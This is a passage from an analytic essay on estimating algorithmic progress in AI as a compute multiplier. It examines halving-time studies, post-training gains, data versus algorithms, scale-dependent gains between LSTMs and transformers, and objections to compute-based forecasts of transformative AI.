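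$$M = e^{(a+b)(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad T_{\text{half}} = \frac{\ln 2}{a+b}.$$

Ho and colleagues fitted variants of this formula to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, using their losses on three standard collections of text. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives nearly the same range, two- to sixfold a year, citing a single 2024 study. Differences in the annual rate compound, so over ten years the slow end of the 95 percent interval implies a multiplier of about 340 and the fast end about 100 million.

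Ho and colleagues avoid choosing a loss threshold by assuming that the choice makes no difference. If a newer model always behaves like an older one with $N$ and $D$ multiplied by fixed factors, the saving is the same at every loss, so $L$ doesn't appear in the expression for $M$.

They also assume that progress was a steady exponential over the whole period, and that the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ never changed, so newer methods gain no more from scale than older ones. Versions with changing exponents fitted the data nearly as well. Most versions had no loss floor $E$, because the data were too poor to estimate it. Without a floor, the formula implies that 2012 methods could reach any loss, however low, with enough compute.

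Another assumption is that all models published on the same date used equally good methods, although some laboratories are ahead of others. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that this can bias the result. If the laboratories with the best methods also run the largest models, the fit attributes to compute gains that came from methods, and progress looks slower than it was. If they use less compute than their rivals, progress looks faster. One of the researchers behind the 8.4-month figure has since called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", because the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. A newer study, described in MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), uses 809 models to estimate company-specific advantages separately.

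As a cross-check, Ho and colleagues went back to fixed performance thresholds. They got halving times of 14.9 months for the performance of the language model Megatron-LM, 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 months for Gopher. But the ranges of loss they used for Megatron-LM and GPT-2 overlap, so the level of performance can hardly explain why one halving time is 2.5 times the other. Much of the difference must be noise from having so few models.

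Their best-known figure, a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, is an extrapolation. The largest saving they saw between any two models in their data was less than 10,000-fold.

### Scores that rise without better prediction

People rarely want a language model just to predict text, and much of what developers do after the main training run improves a model's answers without lowering its loss. Ho and colleagues excluded all such improvements from their analysis.

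In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) measure the gain from such techniques in training compute. They take published test scores for an improved model and look for a larger, unimproved model that did about as well or worse. The ratio of the two models' training compute, called the "compute-equivalent gain", is the multiplier $M$, and it varies enormously from one test to the next.

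| Technique | Small gain | Large gain |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | 1 (translation) | more than 20 (mathematics, factual knowledge) |
| Solved examples in the prompt | about 2 (two question-answering tests) | more than 26 (SuperGLUE, a set of language tests) |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | below 9 (some mathematics tests) | more than 67 (joining letters from several words) |
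| InstructGPT, a model trained on human instructions and preferences | 1 (many language tests) | more than 3,900 (following instructions) |

Many of the large figures are lower bounds because the improved model beat the largest plain model available for comparison. The extra training usually took less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original run. Gains measured by prediction error also depend on the text being predicted. A technique that lets a model look up similar passages while it predicts text was worth a factor of 43 on WikiText-103, one of Ho and colleagues' three collections, and almost nothing on another collection.

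Reasoning models, which learn to work through long solutions before answering, are a more recent case. In Epoch AI's *quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Ho and Berg fitted a curve relating training compute to test scores for OpenAI's ordinary models. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the curve implied that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much training compute to match o1, the first reasoning model. Across early reasoning models, they estimated a gain equivalent to about ten times the training compute, with a range from 1 to 100 times. For one version of Anthropic's Claude, the gain was four times larger on a mathematics competition than on GPQA. About a tenth of the tests showed essentially no improvement.

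The same model can also have several multipliers, depending on how long its users let it think. Ho and Berg separated the effects of new training and longer thinking for Claude and found that they contributed about equally. A forecaster who treats the whole tenfold gain as a reduction in training compute is therefore including gains from computation that the model does when people use it.

Recent experiments help explain how scores can rise with so little extra compute. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that when models were trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning, most of the gain came from choosing well among reasoning patterns they had already learned from their original training text. It found no new patterns. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) attributes most of the effect of short training to getting answers into the required format, but after 2,000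 more steps, accuracy rose from 30 to 41 percent even under lenient marking. If the old model already had most of the ability, both its measured performance and the multiplier depend on how hard the tester tries to bring that ability out.

The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, counts reasoning, tool use, image handling and training on human preferences as important changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". This is right for tasks that a plain model, one without these changes, can't do at all. Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for several programs that let a language model play Minecraft or carry out chemistry experiments, because they had no plain model's score to compare. But the claim is too strong for tasks that a plain model can already do to some extent, because a small improved model can match a large plain one and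 researchers can compare how much compute each used.

### How fast is progress now?

Epoch AI's 2026 essay on software progress lists Ho and colleagues' result as threefold a year, with an interval that updated data have widened to between 1.5 and 64. The newer estimates in its table are mostly higher. They include some gains from post-training, but none includes all of them, because companies publish so little about how much compute they use for post-training.

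Some of the spread comes from averaging over different reference performances. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes a range of capability levels and, for each one, fits a line to the decline over time in the least compute any model had used to reach it. A weighted mean of the slopes gives 60-fold a year, but the weights are subjective. Epoch AI lists the study's median estimate as 16-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which measures progress on a general capability index, gives central estimates of 6, 10 and 20-fold from three analyses of the data.

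Comparing just two models can give a very misleading rate of algorithmic progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a rival model, and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Treated as a rate of progress, that is a fivefold gain every month, or 244 million-fold a year. A safer conclusion is that one company trained its model more efficiently than the other.

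Benchmarks may also overstate how good newer models are, because developers know which ones people watch and can train for them in ways that don't carry over to other work. Epoch AI's author guesses that this calls for only a little more scepticism about fast progress, since models do generalise to some extent, but he can't quantify it.

### Is better data an algorithm?

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two networks look fairly similar. Epoch AI suggests that much of the difference came from better data, along with methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues from experience in the field that few truly algorithmic improvements have had a massive impact,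 and that better data has had a far larger effect than most of the others.

Ho and colleagues' own fit weakly supports the same conclusion. Their central parameter values imply that effective data doubled about every nine months and effective parameters only about every twelve years. Neither rate is statistically distinguishable from zero, and small changes to the fitting procedure can reverse which one grew faster. Only the combined rate is reasonably stable. The fit also can't show whether effective data grew because of better text or better use of the same text.

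*Pretraining progress is mostly data* separates the effect of better data from that of better training recipes. It took a published recipe and a public collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations, using up to 1e19 FLOP per run. Losses on different collections aren't comparable, so it compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Over the six years, better data reduced the compute needed for equal performance by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

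One collection, the Pile, did worse than an older one made of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The Pile's strength is its variety. It includes medical papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, but little of that helps on the ten tests. On a programming test, the ranking might well be different, and so might the measured "progress".

The two factors multiply to about 44, but the experimenters' yearly figure of 1.57 for recipe and data combined compounds to only about 15 over six years. Some of the gap may be noise, but it still shows that gains measured separately don't necessarily multiply when researchers apply both improvements at once.

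A rougher calculation also attributes a large share of the progress to data. Nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for a 600th of the training cost, seven years later. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests splitting that 600 into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for engineering that uses the chips more fully, and 8 for better data, though these are guesses chosen to fit the total. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations needed, so this split implies a compute multiplier of about 40, with the compute needed halving every 16 months. Ho and colleagues' rate would have given a multiplier of about 1,000 over the same seven years.

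Researchers often treat data work as a kind of algorithm. Barnett's catalogue of algorithmic innovations, for example, includes removing duplicate lines from web text and finishing a training run on high-quality data. This classification is reasonable for filtering, which a program can do, but solutions that a company pays mathematicians to write are closer to a raw material than to an algorithm.

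Text generated by a larger model carries over the results of compute already spent on that model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, with about 3 percent of the training compute. That looks like a multiplier of more than 30 only because the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

A forecaster who only wants to know how much compute a run will need can include all of these in the multiplier, whatever they are called, as long as the requirement isn't already based on excellent data. But the forecaster can't extrapolate them all in the same way. Most of the datasets in the 2019–2025 experiment were selected from the same web archive, and there is a limit to how much more careful selection can help. Copying from a larger model has a stricter limit. It reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing level of ability,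 but as Epoch AI points out, it doesn't let a laboratory reach a higher level with the same compute.

### Performance that no model has reached

Researchers made all these measurements at levels of performance that some model had already reached. The forecasts depend on $M(p^*)$, where $p^*$ is transformative performance. Nobody can measure $M(p^*)$ yet, so forecasters use the multiplier for recognising photographs or predicting text instead.

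This probably makes the multiplier too small. Hernandez and Brown started their count with AlexNet, so they left out the advances that had made AlexNet possible. They suggested that DQN, which learned to play video games in 2013, could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo, or more, to play Go equally well. Compared with the still older method of brute-force search, the saving is astronomical. They thought that efficiency might often improve fastest before anyone has achieved the ability in question, when the gains can't yet be measured. Erdil and Besiroglu's halving times are consistent with this, since they shorten as the target gets harder.

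Other evidence suggests that the multiplier is too large. Researchers choose methods and data that raise the scores they can see, and the gains from reasoning training have been largest in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Partly because of such worries, Cotra assumed slower progress than her main evidence showed. Her adjustment was a judgement, and there is no measurement at $p^*$ to test it against.

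If a transformative model were built, its developer could count the operations in the training run and so put an upper limit on $C_{\text{new}}(p^*)$, but $C_{2020}(p^*)$ would still be an estimate.

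## Does one conversion rate hold at every scale?

Better performance usually takes a bigger training run, so a multiplier that changes with performance also changes with scale. Forecasters have to extrapolate their multipliers to much larger runs, because the runs behind the measurements are roughly ten or more orders of magnitude smaller than Davidson's median requirement of 1e36 FLOP.

### Parallel lines

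Suppose that the error of older methods falls with compute as $aC^{-\alpha}$ and the error of newer methods as $bC^{-\beta}$. Error here means the part of the loss above the floor, and the derivation assumes that both families of methods have the same floor. A new run of $C$ FLOP matches an old run of $C_{\text{old}}$ FLOP when

$$a\,C_{\text{old}}^{-\alpha} = b\,C^{-\beta}.$$

Solving for $C_{\text{old}}$ and dividing by $C$ gives the multiplier:

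$$M = \frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C} = k\,C^{\beta/\alpha - 1}, \qquad k = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

The multiplier $M$ doesn't depend on $C$ only if $\alpha = \beta$. On a graph with logarithmic axes, each power law is a straight line and its exponent sets the slope. The horizontal distance between the lines is $\log M$, so $M is constant only if the lines are parallel. If the newer line is steeper, the gap widens as runs grow.

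Slight differences in slope change the multiplier a great deal because the exponents are small. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports a fitted exponent of 0.050 for transformers. If $\alpha$ is 0.050, $\beta$ is 0.06, and $M$ is 10 for a new run of 1e20 FLOP, then the exponent on $C$ is 0.2. The multiplier therefore grows tenfold for every five orders of magnitude of compute, reaching 100 at 1e25 FLOP.

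| New run (FLOP) | Multiplier | Old run needed to match it (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1e20 | 10 | 1e21 |
| 1e25 | 100 | 1e27 |
| 1e30 | 1,000 | 1e33 |
| 1e35 | 10,000 | 1e39 |

Effective compute, $M \times C$, now grows as $C^{\beta/\alpha}$. In the example, a developer who buys ten times as many physical FLOP gets about 16 times as many effective FLOP. A bigger budget therefore also raises the software factor, whereas Davidson multiplies software by hardware and spending as if they were separate factors.

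The same problem arises for test scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* models a general capability score as a straight line in the logarithm of training compute. Its estimates of progress assume that better methods raise the whole line without changing its slope. An appendix considers the case where the slope also changes, so that the gain in capability grows with the budget. Researchers would have to compare old and new methods at several very different budgets to find out which is right, and the paper leaves that to future work.

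### Which run stays fixed?

When lines aren't parallel, the direction of the comparison also matters. Anson Ho, who led the study that found an 8.4-month halving time, raised this in a short essay, *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024). He asks which is larger, the extra compute that 2020 algorithms need to match 2024 performance or the compute that 2024 algorithms save in matching 2020 performance. He notes that people often conflate the two, and that there was little reliable experimental evidence on how much they differ.

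In the example above, old methods need 10 times more compute to match a new run of 1e20 FLOP. But new methods need about 1.5e19 FLOP to match an old run of 1e20 FLOP, which is only about 6.8 times less. The ratios differ because a new run of 1e20 FLOP performs better than an old run of the same size, so the two comparisons are made at different levels of performance. At any one level, there is still just one ratio.

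Most measurements, including Hernandez and Brown's and MIRI's, hold performance fixed at the level an older model reached. If newer methods have the steeper slope, these measurements understate the multiplier for models beyond any yet trained.

With the example's curves, a requirement of 1e36 FLOP for the old methods corresponds to about 3e32 FLOP for the new ones, a multiplier of roughly 3,200. A forecaster who measured a multiplier of 10 at 1e20 FLOP and assumed it was constant would have estimated 1e35 FLOP, which is over 300 times too high. If the slopes were swapped, the estimate would have been too low.

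### From LSTMs to transformers

The best-studied case is the switch from LSTMs to transformers after 2017. An LSTM reads text in order and keeps a running memory of it, while a transformer can look back directly at any earlier text in its context.

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text, with the same context of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). The LSTMs did as well as the transformers on tokens near the start of the context but worse on later ones, which suggested that transformers made better use of long passages. The comparison didn't provide a compute multiplier, because they plotted the results against the number of parameters, not compute.

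*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which researchers led by Hans Gundlach at MIT FutureTech first released in November 2025, makes the comparison in FLOP. The researchers wanted to know which inventions produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated.

They started with a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the gains were small. A newer activation function (the simple formula a network applies to its intermediate results) reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44. Different learning-rate schedules changed the compute by less than 5 percent.

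Even these modest gains don't multiply together. When the researchers reverted four components at once, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, although the product of the separate measurements implied a 3.55-fold loss. A forecaster who multiplies published gains to get a total will therefore tend to overestimate it.

Next they trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and fitted a power law to each family. The exponents for the error above a floor of 1.9 were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a 2017-style transformer and 0.093 for a modern one. The two transformers therefore improve with scale at nearly the same rate, while the LSTM improves more slowly. Putting 0.067 and 0.093 into the formula for $M$ gives an exponent on $C$ of about 0.39, so every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the ratio of the LSTM's required compute to the transformer's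 by about 2.4. At around 1e15 FLOP, the modern transformer was only about eight times as efficient as the LSTM.

The other large gain that grows with scale comes from how developers divide compute between the model and its data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model, while the later Chinchilla rule increases the model and the data roughly in proportion. The MIT researchers calculated the benefit from Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula without training any models. Their expression gives a compute saving of about 1.2-fold for a run that would use 1e20 FLOP under the older rule, 3.7-fold for one that would use 1.3e22 and 46-fold for one that would use 1e25.

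At 1e36 FLOP it gives about 12 million. That figure is not a prediction, but it shows how much the result depends on what "2020 algorithms" means. Correcting this one setting counts as seven orders of magnitude of later progress under the recipe reading, while the multiplier is 1 under the knowledge reading.

### The size of the total

The MIT researchers extrapolated their curves to 1.3e22 FLOP, their figure for the 2023 compute budget. The current version of their paper, revised in November 2026, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. It divides this gain into factors of 352 for the switch from LSTMs to transformers that followed the Kaplan rule, 3.7 for Chinchilla scaling and 2.6 for improvements that don't depend on scale. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of the total when the factors are converted to logarithms so that they add up.

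Those figures differ between versions of the paper. The version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the machine-learning conference ICML listed in 2026 gave a total of 6,930-fold. An early version also reported that scale-dependent changes made up 91 percent of the gains, but at a scale of 2e23 FLOP, the frontier of 2025. The total has halved across versions, though the share has stayed about the same.

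The multiplier also depends on which algorithm's compute is held fixed. The paper formally defines it by the older method's compute, but its published curves give a total near 3,360 only if the modern transformer uses 1.3e22 FLOP and the LSTM has to match its performance. If the LSTM uses 1.3e22 FLOP and the transformer has to match it, the same curves give a factor of only about 350. Both figures correctly describe how much better transformers are than LSTMs "at 1.3e22 FLOP", even though they differ about tenfold.

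### Growth without new ideas

A multiplier that depends on scale can rise every year even if nobody invents anything. In the worked example, suppose developers adopt the new method once and then increase compute fivefold each year. The multiplier then grows by a factor of $5^{0.2}$ each year, or 38 percent. Someone who tracked it would see steady exponential growth and might mistakenly attribute it to a steady flow of discoveries.

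*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* makes this point with a series of increasingly large transformers that all use the same methods, including mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only a few parts of the network for each token. Their multiplier grows 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs. When measured against ordinary "dense" transformers, which use the whole network for every token, it stays at 2 and the rate of progress is zero, because the paper assumes a constant gain from mixture-of-experts.

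This matters for the 8.4-month halving time because Ho and colleagues' formula uses fixed scaling exponents, so it can count a widening gap between two old inventions as continuing improvement. Ho has since endorsed this criticism.

It matters even more for a base year of 2020, because the field had already switched to transformers by then. The switch is already part of $C_{2020}(p)$, so $M_t$ shouldn't include it again. But forecasters often take their rate from data that begin in 2012, which include the growing advantage over LSTMs. Removing the 352-fold gain from the MIT total leaves less than a tenfold gain by 2023 (3.7 times 2.6), some of which also came before 2020. Ho and colleagues' rate of 2.7-fold a year would give about 20-fold over three years.

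The comparison isn't quite fair to the higher figure, because the MIT total excludes gains from better data and from everything developers do after the main training run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes similar progress in the core learning algorithm, with a huge gain from the transformer and perhaps another tenfold since 2018. On this evidence, a rapid rise in $M_t$ after 2020 would have to come mostly from data, post-training or a newer method whose advantage grows with scale.

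### How reliable are the slopes?

The experiments reached only about 1e17 FLOP, so the total for 2023 requires extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. The statistical fits are tight, but the result is very sensitive to the difference in slope between the LSTM and the transformer. When the researchers varied that difference by 25 percent either way, while keeping the LSTM's measured loss at 1e16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Extending the lines to 1e36 FLOP would require extrapolating across almost four times as many orders of magnitude.

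*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reproduced several essential results about language-model scaling using transformers with only two layers and a context of 100 tokens. This gives some support for learning from small models and makes the scale of the MIT experiments less worrying for transformers. It doesn't check the LSTM's slope.

Tuning is a bigger concern. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but the MIT team found very little literature on scaling LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate separately for each family and checked that a two-layer LSTM did worse than their one-layer version, but they acknowledge that wider searches at every size might improve the LSTM's scaling. Their Chinchilla calculation shows that the same transformer looks less and less efficient as it grows when one setting follows the wrong rule. An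 undiscovered mistake of that kind in the LSTM recipe would produce the sort of widening gap they found.

Earlier studies cited in the MIT paper had mixed results on whether methods change the slope. Bansal and colleagues found in 2022 that several translation architectures, including a hybrid of LSTM and transformer, improved similarly with more data. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers had a steeper slope than LSTMs in models of speech.

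A modernised LSTM is the most striking counterexample. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compares transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that can process a training text in parallel. It uses 672 training runs of up to 8.5e22 FLOP and models of up to 7 billion parameters, far larger than those in the MIT experiments. At 22 tokens of training text per parameter, the exponents were 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.050 for the transformer. (These describe the whole loss, with no floor subtracted, so they aren't comparable with the MIT values.) The lines are almost parallel, and xLSTM needed less compute than the transformer to reach the same loss throughout the range.

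The xLSTM result shows that the LSTM's shallow slope isn't unavoidable for a model that reads text with a running memory. It doesn't refute the MIT result, because xLSTM isn't a 2012 method. xLSTM alternates its memory layers with the same kind of feedforward layers that transformers use, and Beck and colleagues trained it with modern techniques. Under the recipe reading of "2012 algorithms", the LSTM's disadvantage grows rapidly with scale. Under the knowledge reading, that growth might largely disappear, but nobody knows whether experts would have found xLSTM within a few years.

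Small differences in scaling exponents matter in a forecast that reaches 1e36 FLOP, even when the curves are "almost parallel". With exponents of 0.050 and 0.047, xLSTM's advantage would shrink about eightfold over fifteen orders of magnitude. The two transformers in the MIT experiments had exponents of 0.089 and 0.093. The researchers considered this difference small enough to treat the improvements between them as independent of scale, but it would change the multiplier almost fivefold over the same range.

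The slope may also depend more on the data than on the network. Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers on text from a series of ever simpler language models, ending with one that chose each word from the previous word alone. The scaling exponents shifted steadily as the text became simpler. If the data largely set the slope, a new architecture trained on the same text should mostly shift the line sideways, so a constant multiplier would work. Better data, however, could change the slope. Since data probably account for much of recent progress, forecasters can't assume that gains since 2020 are the same at every scale just because transformers have changed little.

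The gain from mixture-of-experts is also disputed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, argues that the MIT paper's constant factor of 2 is too low and probably isn't constant. It cites one scaling study that estimates a sevenfold gain at 1e22 FLOP and another that estimates a twentyfold gain at 1e20 FLOP, both rising with compute. The two studies differ widely on the size of the gain, but if either is right that it grows with compute, the zero rate of progress relative to dense transformers is wrong. The revised MIT paper still uses the factor of 2, but accepts that the gain from newer ways of scaling the number of experts might depend on compute.

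### Improvements that pay only in large runs

If the big gains appear only in large runs, small experiments may miss them. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides improvements into "compute-independent" ones, which help about equally at low and high compute, and "compute-dependent" ones, which help a lot in large runs but do little or even harm in small ones. Based on published results, it classes the transformer, mixture-of-experts and two more efficient forms of attention (the mechanism by which a transformer uses earlier text) as compute-dependent. It estimates the transformer's gain at 20- to 50-fold, whereas the compute-independent techniques it reviews each save less than a factor of two.

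They then tested several of these techniques in two sizes of a small GPT-2-style model. The table gives the compute multiplier relative to the plain model of the same size.

| Technique | Group | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
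| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The compute-dependent techniques helped more in the larger model, as the classification predicts. But the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent techniques, which should have stayed constant, fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. At that pace it would vanish at around 220 million parameters, yet developers use these techniques in far larger models. Two model sizes and a fixed number of training steps probably aren't enough to establish a trend.

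The multipliers of 0.93 and 0.96 for multi-query and sparse attention are also hard to explain. In the larger model, both techniques ended with a lower error than the plain model. By the study's own definition, a technique that reaches the plain model's final error within the same number of steps has a multiplier of at least 1. Sanderson and colleagues also estimate that multi-query attention saves no training compute, and they classify it as compute-dependent largely because it makes big models cheaper to run. That benefit doesn't belong in a multiplier on training FLOP.

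The historical survey is therefore stronger evidence than the experiments. Henry Josephson, one of the study's researchers, estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025) concludes that a laboratory with large amounts of compute has a research advantage because it can recognise the value of methods that look useless in small tests. Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few runs are at the frontier. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading laboratories now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which may be enough to reveal these methods' benefits.

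They are partly arguing about different things. The MIT curves support Davidson to some extent, since a transformer was already about eight times as efficient as an LSTM at 1e15 FLOP, and a small run was enough to show this. But the small run couldn't show that the advantage would grow into the thousands. Researchers can discover a method with little compute and still need a great deal more to get most of its benefit.

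The disagreement matters most for forecasts in which methods improve while the supply of compute stays fixed. Using the MIT paper's earlier figures, Forethought compares two efficiency gains between 2017 and 2025: 21,400-fold with actual compute growth, and 155-fold if every run had stayed at 1e18 FLOP. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months in the first case and about every 13 months in the second. The paper's revision has since lowered the totals, so these exact figures are out of date. Most of the gain at fixed compute also came from the switch to transformers, so it is a poor guide to a yearly rate.

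Forethought thinks this evidence could mean that progress without more compute will be fast, as well as that it will be slow. If each new scale of compute opens up a different set of useful methods, we can infer little from the gains available at 1e18 FLOP about those available at 1e27 or 1e32, which might be much larger. The past rate of progress is then a less reliable guide to whether future progress will be slow or fast.

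Forethought extends the argument to reinforcement learning for reasoning, though nobody has measured a curve for it comparable to those for LSTMs and transformers. The technique can't work until the model succeeds fairly often, and small models seem to stop improving much sooner than large ones. Other gains may shrink with scale. Forethought cites a study claiming that filtering the training text helps at low compute but hurts with enough of it. If so, the multiplier for filtering measured in a small run could fall below 1 in a very large one.

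## What if older methods would never reach transformative performance?

A multiplier that changes with scale is hard to extrapolate, but if 2020 methods would stop improving before they reached transformative performance, there may be no finite multiplier. When no amount of compute gets these methods to performance $p$, the requirement $C_{2020}(p)$ is infinite by mathematical convention.

### At the floor and just above it

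Suppose that the loss of 2020 methods falls with compute as

$$L(C) = E + aC^{-\alpha},$$

where $E$ is the loss floor, the error that these methods approach but never get below. The compute they need to reach a target loss $L^*$ is then

$$C_{2020}(L^*) = \begin{cases} \left(\dfrac{a}{L^* - E}\right)^{1/\alpha} & \text{if } L^* > E,\\[2ex] \infty & \text{if } L^* \le E. \end{cases}$$

The forecasting calculation breaks down if older methods could never reach transformative performance, because the requirement $T$ is then infinite. Transformative AI becomes affordable when $T/M_t \le C_t$, and dividing an infinite $T$ by any finite multiplier $M_t$ leaves it infinite. The calculation therefore forecasts "never", even if somebody invents a method in 2030 that needs only 1e28 FLOP. That invention has an infinite multiplier at the target performance, because it replaces an infinite requirement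 with a finite one. No trend in past multipliers could have predicted this, since researchers can measure a multiplier only at a performance level that both the old and the new methods reach.

The compute needed to reach a loss just above the floor is finite, but it rises extremely fast as the target approaches the floor. With an exponent of 0.05, halving the remaining gap $L^* - E$ takes $2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20}$, or about a million, times as much compute. The exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues reported describes the whole loss, with no floor subtracted. Fits that subtract a floor give larger exponents, such as the 0.154 implied by Hoffmann and colleagues' curve, so the table shows both.

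| Share of the remaining gap removed | Extra compute, exponent 0.05 | Extra compute, exponent 0.154 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 1 million times | 90 times |
| 90% | 1e20 times | 3 million times |

Suppose the exponent is the smaller one, the floor is 2.00, and three models have losses of 2.02, 2.01 and 2.00. The two improvements are equal, but the second model has a million times the effective compute of the first, and the third has infinitely more than the second. People who use the models might hardly notice either step. A new model can therefore gain many orders of magnitude in effective compute without being far more capable, if the old methods were already close to their limit.

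Part of any measured loss floor $E$ comes from the text itself, which no method can predict perfectly. Only a limit specific to the older methods matters here. Since a large enough neural network can represent almost any function, such a limit would probably come from something other than the network's capacity, such as a training procedure that can't find the right parameters. Forecasters also don't know what loss corresponds to transformative performance, or whether any does, so they couldn't determine whether 2020 methods could reach it even if they measured $E$ exactly.

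### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety, attacked Cotra's forecast in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. In the essay's dialogue, an imaginary representative of Open Philanthropy suggests that Cotra's calculation gives at least a soft upper limit on the compute required. Yudkowsky answers that the limit holds only if the architecture can work at all, which he thinks is probably false. He imagines developers scaling up the exact GPT architecture to the size Cotra calculated and training it with the techniques of the day. He mostly expects the loss to level off "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level", and he uses the name GPT-4, a model that didn't exist yet, for roughly the best that this approach would achieve. Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, quotes the passage in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*.

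He also argues that the first transformative system may use computation in a way that makes Cotra's quantities irrelevant. For example, if an important part of the system isn't a neural network, her figures for parameters and training examples may not describe anything in it.

Yudkowsky argued that compute can't simply replace missing ideas. He applied Cotra's rate of progress to two past systems, in a passage reprinted in *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. If better methods halve the compute requirement every two to three years, then researchers with only pre-2017 techniques should have been able to match GPT-2 with about twice its compute. With 2006 techniques and 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute, they should have been able to build a program that played Go at a professional level. He considered both implausible.

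The GPT-2 test is strong evidence against a slow, constant rate of progress. If the curves from the MIT experiments on LSTMs and transformers extrapolate, the transformer's advantage at 2023 compute budgets is a factor in the hundreds, so a factor of two for GPT-2 looks much too low. But that advantage is still finite, so a forecaster could accept the result, adopt a larger multiplier and keep using "FLOP with 2020 algorithms" as the unit.

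The Go test comes closer to showing a real limit. In 2006, researchers were only starting to find initial parameter values that let them train networks with several layers, and their technique still failed with too many layers. Extra compute alone wouldn't have given them a deep network. Under the knowledge reading, however, they would also have had two to five years to experiment with the new machines. AlexNet appeared six years later, in 2012, on ordinary hardware, so it's quite possible that they would have learned to train deep networks in that time. The test is decisive only if researchers are limited to the training methods of 2006.

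### "What does it even mean?"

In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, raised the more basic question of whether old methods with more compute could match new ones. Her examples, which *Biological Anchors* quotes, were alpha-beta pruning against AlphaGo, support vector machines against modern image classifiers, and Eliza-style chatbots against GPT-3.

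The three comparisons fail in different ways. Alpha-beta pruning, a way of searching through possible moves in a game, would in principle play perfectly if it searched them all, so its compute requirement is finite but enormous. Support vector machines are an older kind of classifier. Kosoy specified that they get the same training data as the newer method, so the data may limit them however much compute they have. Eliza, a program from the 1960s, replied with prewritten patterns and had no training run to enlarge, so its compute requirement for matching GPT-3 really is infinite.

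Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, replied that every algorithm has a range of compute budgets over which extra compute helps, and that returns diminish steeply beyond it. New algorithms do only a little better than old ones within the old algorithms' range, and they help mainly by making use of much larger budgets. Xu would therefore attribute most of the resulting improvement to hardware, even though the new algorithm made the extra hardware useful.

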